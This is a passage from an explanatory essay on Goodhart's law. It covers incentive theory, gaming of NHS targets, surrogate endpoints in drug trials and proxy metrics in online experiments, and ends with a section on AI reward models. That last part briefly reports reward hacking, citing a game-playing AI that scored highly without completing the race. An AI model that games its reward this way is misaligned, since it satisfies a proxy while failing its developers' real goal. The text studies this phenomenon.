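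The differences matter when deciding what to fix. Suppose a school pays its teachers for good exam results. If they neglect music because it isn't examined, Kerr's complaint applies, though the results may still measure mathematics accurately. If good results no longer predict success at university as they once did, Goodhart's law applies. If the teachers drill pupils in likely questions, making the scores less accurate and the teaching worse, the school has Campbell's problem, and adding a music exam won't solve it.

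### Why weak rewards can be best

Economists had long objected to strong rewards because of risk. If pay depends heavily on a noisy measure, workers can lose money through bad luck, and employers have to compensate them for that risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) added an argument that holds even if workers don't mind risk. Most jobs involve several tasks, some of which employers can measure much better than others, and a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

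Take a worker with one measured task and one unmeasured task. Leaving risk aside, the model's best reward for each unit of measured work is

reward = v₁ − k × v₂

Here v₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

For example, suppose a mechanic's employer can count repairs but not safety checks. Each extra repair is worth $10 and each check $8, and the mechanic skips one check for every two extra repairs. The best bonus is $10 − 0.5 × $8 = $6 per repair. If a check is worth $25, because a missed fault can cause an accident, the formula gives −$2.50, so the employer should pay no bonus for repairs, even though they are valuable and easy to count.

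The most extreme case is a worker who cares about how much she works but not about how she divides the time. Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and her pupils need both exam practice and help in thinking for themselves. Without a bonus she has no reason to favour either, but with even a tiny bonus for exam results, she does best by spending all 40 hours on exam practice. If pupils who get only one of the two learn nothing useful, any exam bonus is worse than no bonus.

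This argument holds only if the teacher does useful work for a fixed salary. If she would do nothing without a bonus, removing it would leave the pupils with neither kind of teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs. The garage could pay one mechanic by the repair and employ another on a fixed salary to do the checks.

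### Baker's formula for distortion

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion is the degree to which actions that raise the measure differ from actions that raise the objective. A simple version of the model, without risk, shows how much is lost to distortion.

Let a = (a₁, a₂, …) be the effort an employee puts into each kind of action. This effort costs the employee ½(a·a), half the squared length of a, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The measure is g·a and the objective is f·a, so g lists how much each action adds to the measure and f lists how much it adds to the objective.

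If the employer pays b for each unit of the measure, the employee maximises b(g·a) − ½(a·a) by choosing a = bg. In other words, the employee puts effort into each action in proportion to its effect on the measure. The surplus, which is the objective minus the cost of the effort, is then

b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

This is largest when b = (f·g)/(g·g), and its value there is (f·g)²/(2g·g). If the employer could pay for the objective directly, the employee would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½(f·f). Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

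share of the ideal surplus = (f·g)² / [(f·f)(g·g)] = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows.

Suppose two actions are equally useful but the measure captures only one of them, so f = (1,1) and g = (1,0). The best rate is 1. The employee chooses a = (1,0), which adds 1 to the objective at a cost of ½, leaving a surplus of ½. The ideal choice, (1,1), would add 2 at a cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1. The measure therefore yields half the possible surplus, which equals the squared cosine of the 45-degree angle between f and g.

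| Problem with the measure | f | g | Best reward rate | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 100% |
| It leaves out one of two useful actions | (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 50% |
| A useless action raises it as much as the useful one | (1,0) | (1,1) | 0.5 | 50% |
| A useless action raises it three times as much | (1,0) | (1,3) | 0.1 | 10% |

The share lost is the same in the second and third rows, but the best rate is only half as high when employees can raise the measure with useless work, such as falsifying records. In this model, paying more than twice the best rate is worse than offering no reward, because the effort costs more than it achieves and the surplus is negative.

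Baker's formula is more favorable to distorted measures than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since some reward is always better than none unless f and g are at right angles. But the simple version assumes that employees do nothing without a reward, and that effort on one action doesn't make the others harder. A reward therefore has no useful work to displace. The teacher with a fixed salary violates both assumptions. Whether a distorted measure does more good than harm depends largely on which description better fits the particular workplace.

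Baker also explains how a measure can correlate well with the objective and still be badly distorted. Suppose the owner of an ice-cream shop wants profit and judges the manager by the number of customers. On a common scale, the weather moves profit and the customer count by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 10. Other chance events affect only the customer count, adding variation with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between customers and profit is then 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96.

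But the manager can't change the weather. The easiest way for her to attract more customers may be to give away ice cream, which adds nothing to profit. The two numbers are correlated because the weather affects both, but distortion depends on how the manager's own actions affect them. Past records may contain no evidence of those effects if nobody has yet had a reason to give away ice cream.

### The four-hour target

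England's hospital targets are a good test of these ideas because researchers have studied both how staff gamed them and whether patients survived. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS). The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target but gave most weight to a few key ones. Managers who did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. One target limited patients' time in an emergency department to four hours.

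Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence from auditors, inspectors, surveys and parliamentary reports up to about 2005. The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. Waits for planned treatment also fell, and by March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where managers did not face the same ratings and penalties, 10, 16 and 22 percent of those on the lists had waited that long.

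Some of the improvement came from gaming. Bevan and Hood describe several ways in which hospitals met their emergency targets:

- They drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government was measuring performance.
- They left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming in.
- They put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for a hospital bed.

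In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients left the emergency department within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but faulty memory seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Other health targets had worse effects. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to get under the limit. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

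Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of the organisations examined. Some of those studies covered only a few dozen hospitals, and inspectors may have missed cases, so the true share could be quite different.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the four-hour target affected patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to meet the four-hour limit for 95 percent of patients. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

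The economists had no reliable records from before the target and no English hospitals without the target to use as a comparison, so they used a sharp spike in the number of patients who left just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits below three hours and above six hours and 40 minutes, where they assumed that the target had little effect. The curve estimates how many patients would have left at each time in between without the target. Comparing this estimate with the actual numbers shows how many patients hospitals moved out before four hours who would otherwise have left later.

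They then estimated how many of the patients who left in the hour before the limit would have died without the target. The estimate accounted for how the target had changed the mix of patients in that hour, since people with longer waits tend to be sicker. The effect of the target is the difference between the estimated and actual deaths.

For patients who left between three hours and six hours 40 minutes, the target cut the average wait by 21 minutes. Patients who left before the limit only because of the target waited 59 minutes less. Among those who left in the last hour before the limit, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent, or 0.4 percentage points, which is about one fewer death for every 250 patients. The effect shrank to about 3 percent after a year. The version Gruber and colleagues published in 2023 reports the same reductions of 21 minutes and 14 percent.

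The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and the share of patients admitted to hospital rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or time in hospital, so doctors probably made many of them to end the patient's measured wait. The government still paid hospitals for each admission, and total spending over 30 days rose by about 5 percent. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at $43,000 for each year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasted only one year and caused no later spending.

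Shorter waits seem to explain the lower mortality better than the extra admissions do. The target cut waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and their mortality also fell most, although the target did not increase their admissions more than other patients'. On days when the wards were full, the target produced fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives. The economists cautioned in a VoxEU column that these comparisons do not prove cause. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a separate English study of more than 5 million patients, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. This fits the same explanation, though sicker patients may also wait longer for other reasons.

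The most questionable assumption in the main estimate is that the patients whom staff hurried through were like those who stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried healthier patients, the target would appear to save lives even if it didn't. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing patient characteristics that the target could not change. The two groups were similar in age and in the death rates predicted from their age, sex, medical history and means of arrival. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too low, if it had any effect.

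The estimate also takes the hospitals' staff and computer systems as given, so it measures the effect of suddenly removing the four-hour limit rather than what the target had done since 2004, when hospitals began to reorganise around it. It leaves out patients outside the emergency department, such as those whose operations the hospital had cancelled.

Bevan and Hood counted the peak in departures at four hours as evidence of gaming. Gruber and colleagues studied the same kind of peak in later data and found that it included patients who would otherwise have died. They estimated that hospitals had probably misrecorded less than 1 percent of times, so false recording did not explain most of the peak. Doctors were hurrying patients to meet an arbitrary deadline, and for many of those patients this was right. Strathern's sentence is therefore too strong, because making four hours a target improved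 care even though it made the measure less accurate.

### When a distorted measure is still worth using

The mechanic's formula helps to explain why the eye hospital's target led to patients losing their sight while the emergency department target saved lives. If the eye hospital gave up one follow-up for each extra new appointment, then k was 1, and the target did harm whenever a follow-up was worth more than a new appointment, as it clearly was for patients at risk of blindness. In emergency departments, faster treatment mostly replaced time spent waiting. The main known drawbacks were needless tests and admissions, and their harm was largely financial.

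The effect of a target also depends on how well people would do the job without it. A nurse quoted by Gruber and colleagues remembered patients spending 12 hours on trolleys before the target came in. A crude target can do less harm where goodwill alone has left a serious problem unsolved for years than where professionals already balance their tasks well. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for a fixed salary in the second case.

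How people game a target depends partly on how it is set. If next year's target depends on this year's result, managers have a reason not to do too well. Soviet factory directors knew this, so a sensible one would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. A single standard for everyone avoids this problem, but gives those who already exceed it no reason to keep doing so. Bevan and Hood point out that correcting either problem tends to make the other worse.

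Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits, in-person inspections and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure. Their most disturbing example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. An analysis of past death records would have identified him in 1988. But they think that if Shipman had known deaths were being monitored, and the threshold for raising an alarm, he would probably have kept below it. Uncertainty also means that honest staff can't tell exactly what inspectors will hold against them. Random visits are a reasonable compromise, because a hospital can know all the rules without knowing when to bring in extra staff for an inspection.

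## Testing a proxy before relying on it: medicine and online experiments since 1989

A proxy can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by assigning patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six irregular beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for encainide and flecainide, which 755 patients took while 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped this comparison after an average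 of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying about 2.5 times as often as those on the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The increase was even larger for deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

A small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had already given a similar result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on a placebo. Yet among the patients whose hearts the researchers could still record in the sixth week, only 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic and noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival. Their arrhythmia measure left out anyone who had died, so a drug that killed the patients with the worst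 heart rhythms would have scored well on it.

Other treatments have failed in the same way. According to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, hormone replacement therapy improved blood fat levels in postmenopausal women but increased heart attacks and deaths, and fluoride made bones denser but increased fractures.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate that IFP, a US think tank, describes as the first influential statistical one. Under his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions. Here A is the treatment, S is the surrogate, Y is the outcome, and P(Y | S) is the probability of each outcome among patients with a given surrogate value.

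- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | A) ≠ P(S)
- The treatment affects the outcome: P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y)
- The surrogate is related to the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome: P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because most drugs have more than one effect. Suppose two patients each have two irregular heartbeats an hour, one because of a drug and the other naturally. If the patient on the drug is more likely to die, the number of irregular beats is not a valid surrogate. The condition fails whenever a drug affects survival in a way that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

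Predicting a drug's effect from a surrogate can fail even if the drug works entirely through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this happens when something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients are robust, with normal blood pressure and a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years. The other half are frail, with high blood pressure and a 60 percent chance. A drug gives every frail patient normal blood pressure, which raises their chance to 70 percent, and it has no other effect. Overall survival rises from 75 to 80 percent. But an analyst who knows only that untreated people with normal blood pressure have a 90 percent chance would expect overall survival to rise to 90 percent, a gain three times the real one.

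It is also hard to show that a surrogate meets the condition. A trial may find no remaining difference between treated and untreated patients because it is too small. And the check requires data on the outcome itself, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* calls Prentice's criteria and other methods based on a single trial stringent, and says they may work well only for ideal surrogates.

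### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers can instead accept that surrogates are imperfect and check how well a given surrogate has predicted the results of past trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted framework with three levels of evidence. The weakest level is a plausible biological reason to expect the surrogate to be related to the outcome. The middle level is evidence that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The strongest is evidence that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

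A trial published in November 2026 shows why a biological reason for trusting a proxy is weak evidence. Lipoprotein(a) is a particle in the blood that can contribute to blocked arteries. Ionis developed the drug pelacarsen to lower it, and calls high levels a cause of cardiovascular disease. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) reports that after a year, patients on pelacarsen had a lipoprotein(a) level of 64 nanomoles per litre, compared with 233 for those on a placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3 percent of the pelacarsen group and 12.1 percent of the placebo group had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event.

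According to BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026), 35 percent of patients stopped taking pelacarsen early, but those who took it without interruption did no better than similar patients on the placebo. Lipoprotein(a) may still damage arteries over a lifetime. These patients already had cardiovascular disease, and lowering lipoprotein(a) earlier, or by more, might help. But the trial does not support approving pelacarsen based on its effect on lipoprotein(a).

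To get the strongest kind of evidence, researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. In cancer trials they usually express each effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among the others. They then fit a line through the trials, often giving more weight to those with more precise results:

log(hazard ratio for death) = α + β × log(hazard ratio for the surrogate) + error

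If α is 0 and β is 0.8, a drug that cuts the rate of tumour progression by 30 percent should cut the death rate by about 25 percent, because 0.7 to the power of 0.8 is about 0.75. How reliable this prediction is depends partly on R², the share of the variation in the drugs' effects on survival that the line accounts for.

Comparing results across trials can reveal a problem that wouldn't show up in data on individual patients. In every trial, patients whose tumours shrink may live longer, perhaps because they were healthier to begin with. But if the drugs that shrink the most tumours don't extend life the most, R² across the trials will be low.

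*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the demanding standard that the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets for surrogates. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85. It rejects a surrogate if the upper end is 0.70 or less.

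### How often surrogates pass

Most surrogates in recent reviews fall well short of this. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) covers 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, consistently had high-quality evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. That result applies to colon cancer that has not spread to distant organs. Once it has spread, doctors use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies, which had a median R² of 0.55. The share of patients whose tumours shrink had a median R² of 0.33.

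Often nobody has collected the evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* looks at cancer treatments assessed by NICE, which advises the NHS on what to fund. Of 37 surrogates in the appraisals, 11 had support from randomised trials and 7 had no supporting evidence. Outside cancer, Craven (2024), in *Study*, reports that 22 of 37 surrogates on a list published by the FDA had no meta-analysis (an analysis combining the results of several studies) linking them to a clinical outcome. Where meta-analyses had usable figures, only 10 of 59 surrogate-outcome pairs showed a strong association. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that 1 in 15 of the FDA's own validation studies in cancer found a strong correlation with survival.

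Future evidence may be no better. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that 37 percent of cancer drug approvals between 2021 and 2025 relied on a study without a comparison group, up from 13 percent between 2006 and 2010. Such a study can't estimate how much a drug extends life, so researchers can't use it to test whether a proxy predicts that effect.

A surrogate can still be valid when the evidence for it is weak. In simulations of cancer screening where the surrogate was valid, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that trials detected an effect on the number of advanced cancers 76 percent of the time, but an effect on deaths only 37 percent of the time. Many trials would therefore find a benefit on the surrogate and miss the benefit on deaths. One such trial is not enough to reject the surrogate, though critics have sometimes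 treated it that way.

An unreliable surrogate can also be worth using if waiting does harm. Suppose ten drugs improve a surrogate, and measuring survival would take another three years. Six would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the other four would each cause 500 deaths a year. Approving all ten now would save 18,000 lives over the three years and cause 6,000 deaths. If only three saved lives and the other seven caused deaths at the same rates, early approval would save 9,000 lives and cause 10,500 deaths. The right choice depends on how many drugs fail and how much harm they do, as well as on R².

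People disagree about what early approval has achieved. BioSpace's *Drug pricing watchdog calls for increased transparency into FDA’s accelerated approval decisions* quotes the chief science officer of the National Pharmaceutical Council, who cites an estimate that the FDA's accelerated approvals have given cancer patients more than 250,000 extra years of life. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit*, the paper on prostate cancer drugs, cites evidence that surrogates save relatively little time, and a review in which only 14 percent of cancer drugs approved on a surrogate later showed longer survival. Both could be right if a few very effective drugs account for most of the gain.

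### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome even when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can occur without a harmful side effect.

Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 unit in 90 percent of patients, and each unit improves their outcome by 0.1. In the other 10 percent it lowers the surrogate by 3 units, and each unit is worth 1 to them. The average effects are:

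surrogate: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

outcome: 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 3 × 1 = −0.21

More of the surrogate is good for every patient, and the treatment increases the average amount, but patients do worse on average because the treatment reduces the surrogate in those who need it most. So knowing that the surrogate improves outcomes is not enough to rule out the surrogate paradox, a point that *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes in general terms.

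*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out:

- Patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- For any level of the surrogate, at least as many patients exceed it with the treatment as without it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

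In symbols, with superscript 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, the second condition is P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s, and the third is P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s and y. If the treatment only moved patients to higher surrogate values and left outcomes at each value unchanged, the average outcome could not fall. It still can't fall if outcomes at each value are also at least as good with the treatment.

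Patients' starting levels determine whether the example visibly breaks the second condition. If they all start at the same level, the 10 percent who lose 3 units will stand out. But suppose the 90 percent are split evenly among starting levels of 0, 1 and 2, and the other 10 percent start at 3. An outcome is again worth 0.1 per unit to the majority and 1 per unit to the minority.

| Surrogate value | Patients without treatment | Average outcome without treatment | Patients with treatment | Average outcome with treatment |
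|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.1 | 30% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.2 | 30% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 3 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Outcomes rise with the surrogate in both groups, and the treated group has more patients above every level. Only the bottom row and the outcomes at a surrogate value of 3 show the problem. The untreated patients at 3 are the minority who benefit greatly from treatment, while the treated patients at 3 are from the majority who have moved up from 2.

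An analyst can check the first condition with old data and the second with a short trial of the new treatment. The third requires outcomes for people who have had the new treatment, and nobody has those yet. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several ways statisticians have tried to address this problem, including work on how far a new study can differ from earlier ones before the paradox becomes possible.

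### Bing's broken search results

Online companies face the same problem on a larger scale, since some run thousands of randomised experiments on their users. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent.

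The bug made Bing's results worse, so users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads were now relatively more relevant. Bing's executives judged its long-term progress by its share of all queries and by revenue, so the bug looked like a great success. Over time, users would presumably have switched to a competitor.

To find a better measure, Kohavi's team split the number of queries into three parts:

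queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.4, the total rises to 24,000. But if users then have only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 19,200, below the original 20,000.

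The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a low number may mean that users found their answer quickly or that they gave up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of the criterion, reasoning that satisfied users return more often.

Sessions per user is closer to the goal but harder to use. With most measures, a longer experiment gives a more precise estimate because more users take part. With sessions per user, the gap between light and heavy users also widens over time, which roughly cancels the benefit of the extra users. Kohavi and colleagues found that the estimate became hardly any more precise over 31 days. A more precise estimate requires including more users each day, which leaves fewer for other experiments.

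Revenue still matters to a company, so the team wanted to raise it without reducing measures such as sessions per user. Companies now call such measures guardrail metrics. They reject any version that makes a guardrail metric worse, but they don't use the metric to choose the winner. In a later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a Bing experiment with a new layout for ad titles. It raised revenue so much that it set off an automatic alarm, since such a large increase usually means a bug. This increase was real: revenue rose by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, with no significant harm to the main measures of users' experience.

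Revenue alone could not have distinguished the good change from the bug. But a guardrail result of "no significant harm" is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough to detect harm that matters. Suppose a company can't reliably detect a 0.5 percent fall in sessions per user, and it introduces 20 changes that each cause a fall of that size. Every change may pass the guardrail, even though together they cut sessions by almost 10 percent. Hitch's warning about criteria that need more and more constraints applies to guardrails too.

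Sometimes software records a measure wrongly. Bing once added code that made pages slightly slower to open, and users seemed to click more. When a user moves to another page, several browsers often cancel the message that reports the click, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. The team could recognise the error because Internet Explorer, which didn't cancel the messages, showed no increase in similar cases.

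### Predicting the long run

A company or government can also combine several early results into a prediction of the later one. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang call this prediction a surrogate index. It takes two sets of data. The first is historical and includes people's early results and their long-term outcomes. Analysts use it to estimate

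μ(S, X) = the average long-term outcome of people with early results S and background X

The second comes from a new experiment that has only early results so far. The analysts calculate μ for everyone in the experiment and estimate the long-term effect as the average μ in the treated group minus the average μ in the untreated group.

For example, suppose that people who have a job a year after losing their last one go on to work 70 percent of the time, and those without one work 30 percent of the time. A training programme raises the share with a job after one year from 40 to 50 percent. The index is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 percent without training and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 percent with it, so the estimated long-term gain is four percentage points.

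*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions this relies on. First, no unobserved factor can affect both who gets the training and how they do afterwards, which random assignment ensures. Second, Prentice's last condition must hold, so the training must affect later employment only through the early results in the index. Third, early results must predict later ones the same way in both datasets.

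If the training mostly places people in temporary jobs, Prentice's condition fails. Suppose participants who have a job after a year go on to work only 60 percent of the time. The true figure with training is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 percent, and the programme does slight harm. Adding the type of job to the index might fix this, which is why analysts include many early results. If the historical data come from a boom and the experiment takes place in a recession, the last assumption fails instead, and more early results may not help.

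Athey and her colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California whose long-term results were already known. Using only employment data from the first year and a half, they predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years quite accurately. This is encouraging, but the case is unusually favourable because the early results and the long-term outcome both measure employment.

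*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, in which a company used an index to decide how to treat different customers. Once the index included more than the first month of data, estimates based on it were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing treatments by revenue from the first one to six months had no detectable benefit.

Short-term revenue can be a misleading guide to longer-term revenue, as a hypothetical subscription shows. Customers pay $10 a month, and half of them cancel after six months. If the company takes $3 a month off the price for the first six months, only a fifth cancel. The discount lowers revenue per customer from $60 to $42 over the first six months but raises it from $120 to $138 over 18 months.

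### Learning from past experiments

Prentice's condition is hard to verify, so some companies instead check whether a proxy moved with the long-term goal in past experiments. This is close to the trial-level approach in medicine, but an online company may have hundreds of experiments to compare. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) used 307 experiments from a large recommendation system.

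The obvious test, correlating the measured effects on the proxy with those on the goal, can mislead because the same users produce the random noise in both. If the treatment group happens to get more of the enthusiastic users, its clicks and long-term visits will both look higher even if the change had no effect.

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. The true effects on the proxy and the goal have a variance of 0.01 each and a correlation of only 0.2. The noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between the measured effects is then

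(0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) / (0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.53

An analyst would think the proxy was much better than it is. If the noise in the two measures were unrelated, the result would be 0.002/0.03, or about 0.07, and the analyst would underrate the proxy. In the real experiments, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the goal, so analysts would usually overrate them. Analysts can correct for this by estimating the noise from the differences between users within each experiment, then working out what pattern of true effects would best explain the measurements.

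Noise also affects which proxy to use in the next experiment. The researchers define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the goal:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the goal but is very noisy, with a variance ratio of 8 in a small experiment. Proxy B has a true correlation of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.5. In the small experiment, A's quality is 0.8/√9 ≈ 0.27 and B's is 0.5/√1.5 ≈ 0.41, so B is better. With 100 times as many users, the noise variance falls to a hundredth, and A is better, at 0.77 to B's 0.50. Because the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, the researchers' method adjusts the weights in a combined proxy to that size.

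On experiments left out of the fitting, their combined proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure and 0.28 for an earlier way of combining measures. The gains are small, and none of the figures is high. Under the researchers' assumptions, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy moves in the same direction as the true effect on the goal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The errors are less serious than that rate suggests, because many of the true effects are probably tiny and the company would normally act only on a clear result. Correlation is also a poor guide to decision loss, as the example of the twenty options showed.

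Provenzano's simulations showed that correcting for noise is not always worthwhile. If all the candidate proxies are biased upwards by about the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, but a correction based on a few hundred experiments can add errors.

### Treatments unlike the old ones

All these methods use what happened under past treatments to judge a new one. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a new experiment's effects come from the same distribution as the old ones, and warn that their method may do badly where conditions change quickly. Anyone using the job-training index must assume that a job after one year will mean the same for future participants as it did for past ones.

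Suppose a news site has run 200 layout experiments, and in all of them the changes that raised clicks also brought readers back. The site then tests misleading headlines for the first time. The earlier experiments contain no information about how readers respond to being misled, and another 200 layout experiments would not help.

Doctors have the same difficulty with new classes of drug. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* recommends validating a surrogate separately for each drug class and each stage of treatment. The review of colorectal cancer surrogates calls for reassessing them now that patients receive immunotherapy. This is sensible but difficult for the first drugs in a class, which have no earlier trials to draw on and for which a quick answer would be most valuable.

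A surrogate's failure may not carry over to other cases either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying CAST's results to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

The only direct way to check a proxy is to keep measuring the goal after acting on the proxy. An online company can withhold a change from some users for several months and see whether they return more or less often than the rest. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, companies that get a drug approved on a surrogate must run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. But some of those trials don't measure the benefit directly, and a trial that uses the same surrogate again can show only that the drug still changes the surrogate. A 2025 study of 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer, reported by AJMC, urged that confirmatory trials address clinical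 benefit more consistently.

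## Optimising AI systems against a proxy, 2016–2026

An online company that tests two versions of its website chooses between two options, whereas a developer who trains an AI system in effect searches a vast number of possible behaviours for one that scores well. That search can find behaviour that nobody had in mind when they chose the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an early case that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016, in which a program that had learned to collect points in a racing video game got a high score without completing the course.

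Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's score is a proxy for the real goal, which is to produce answers that people want.

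A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n increases the optimisation pressure, which is how intensively the method searches for a high proxy score.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can separate a proxy from a goal:

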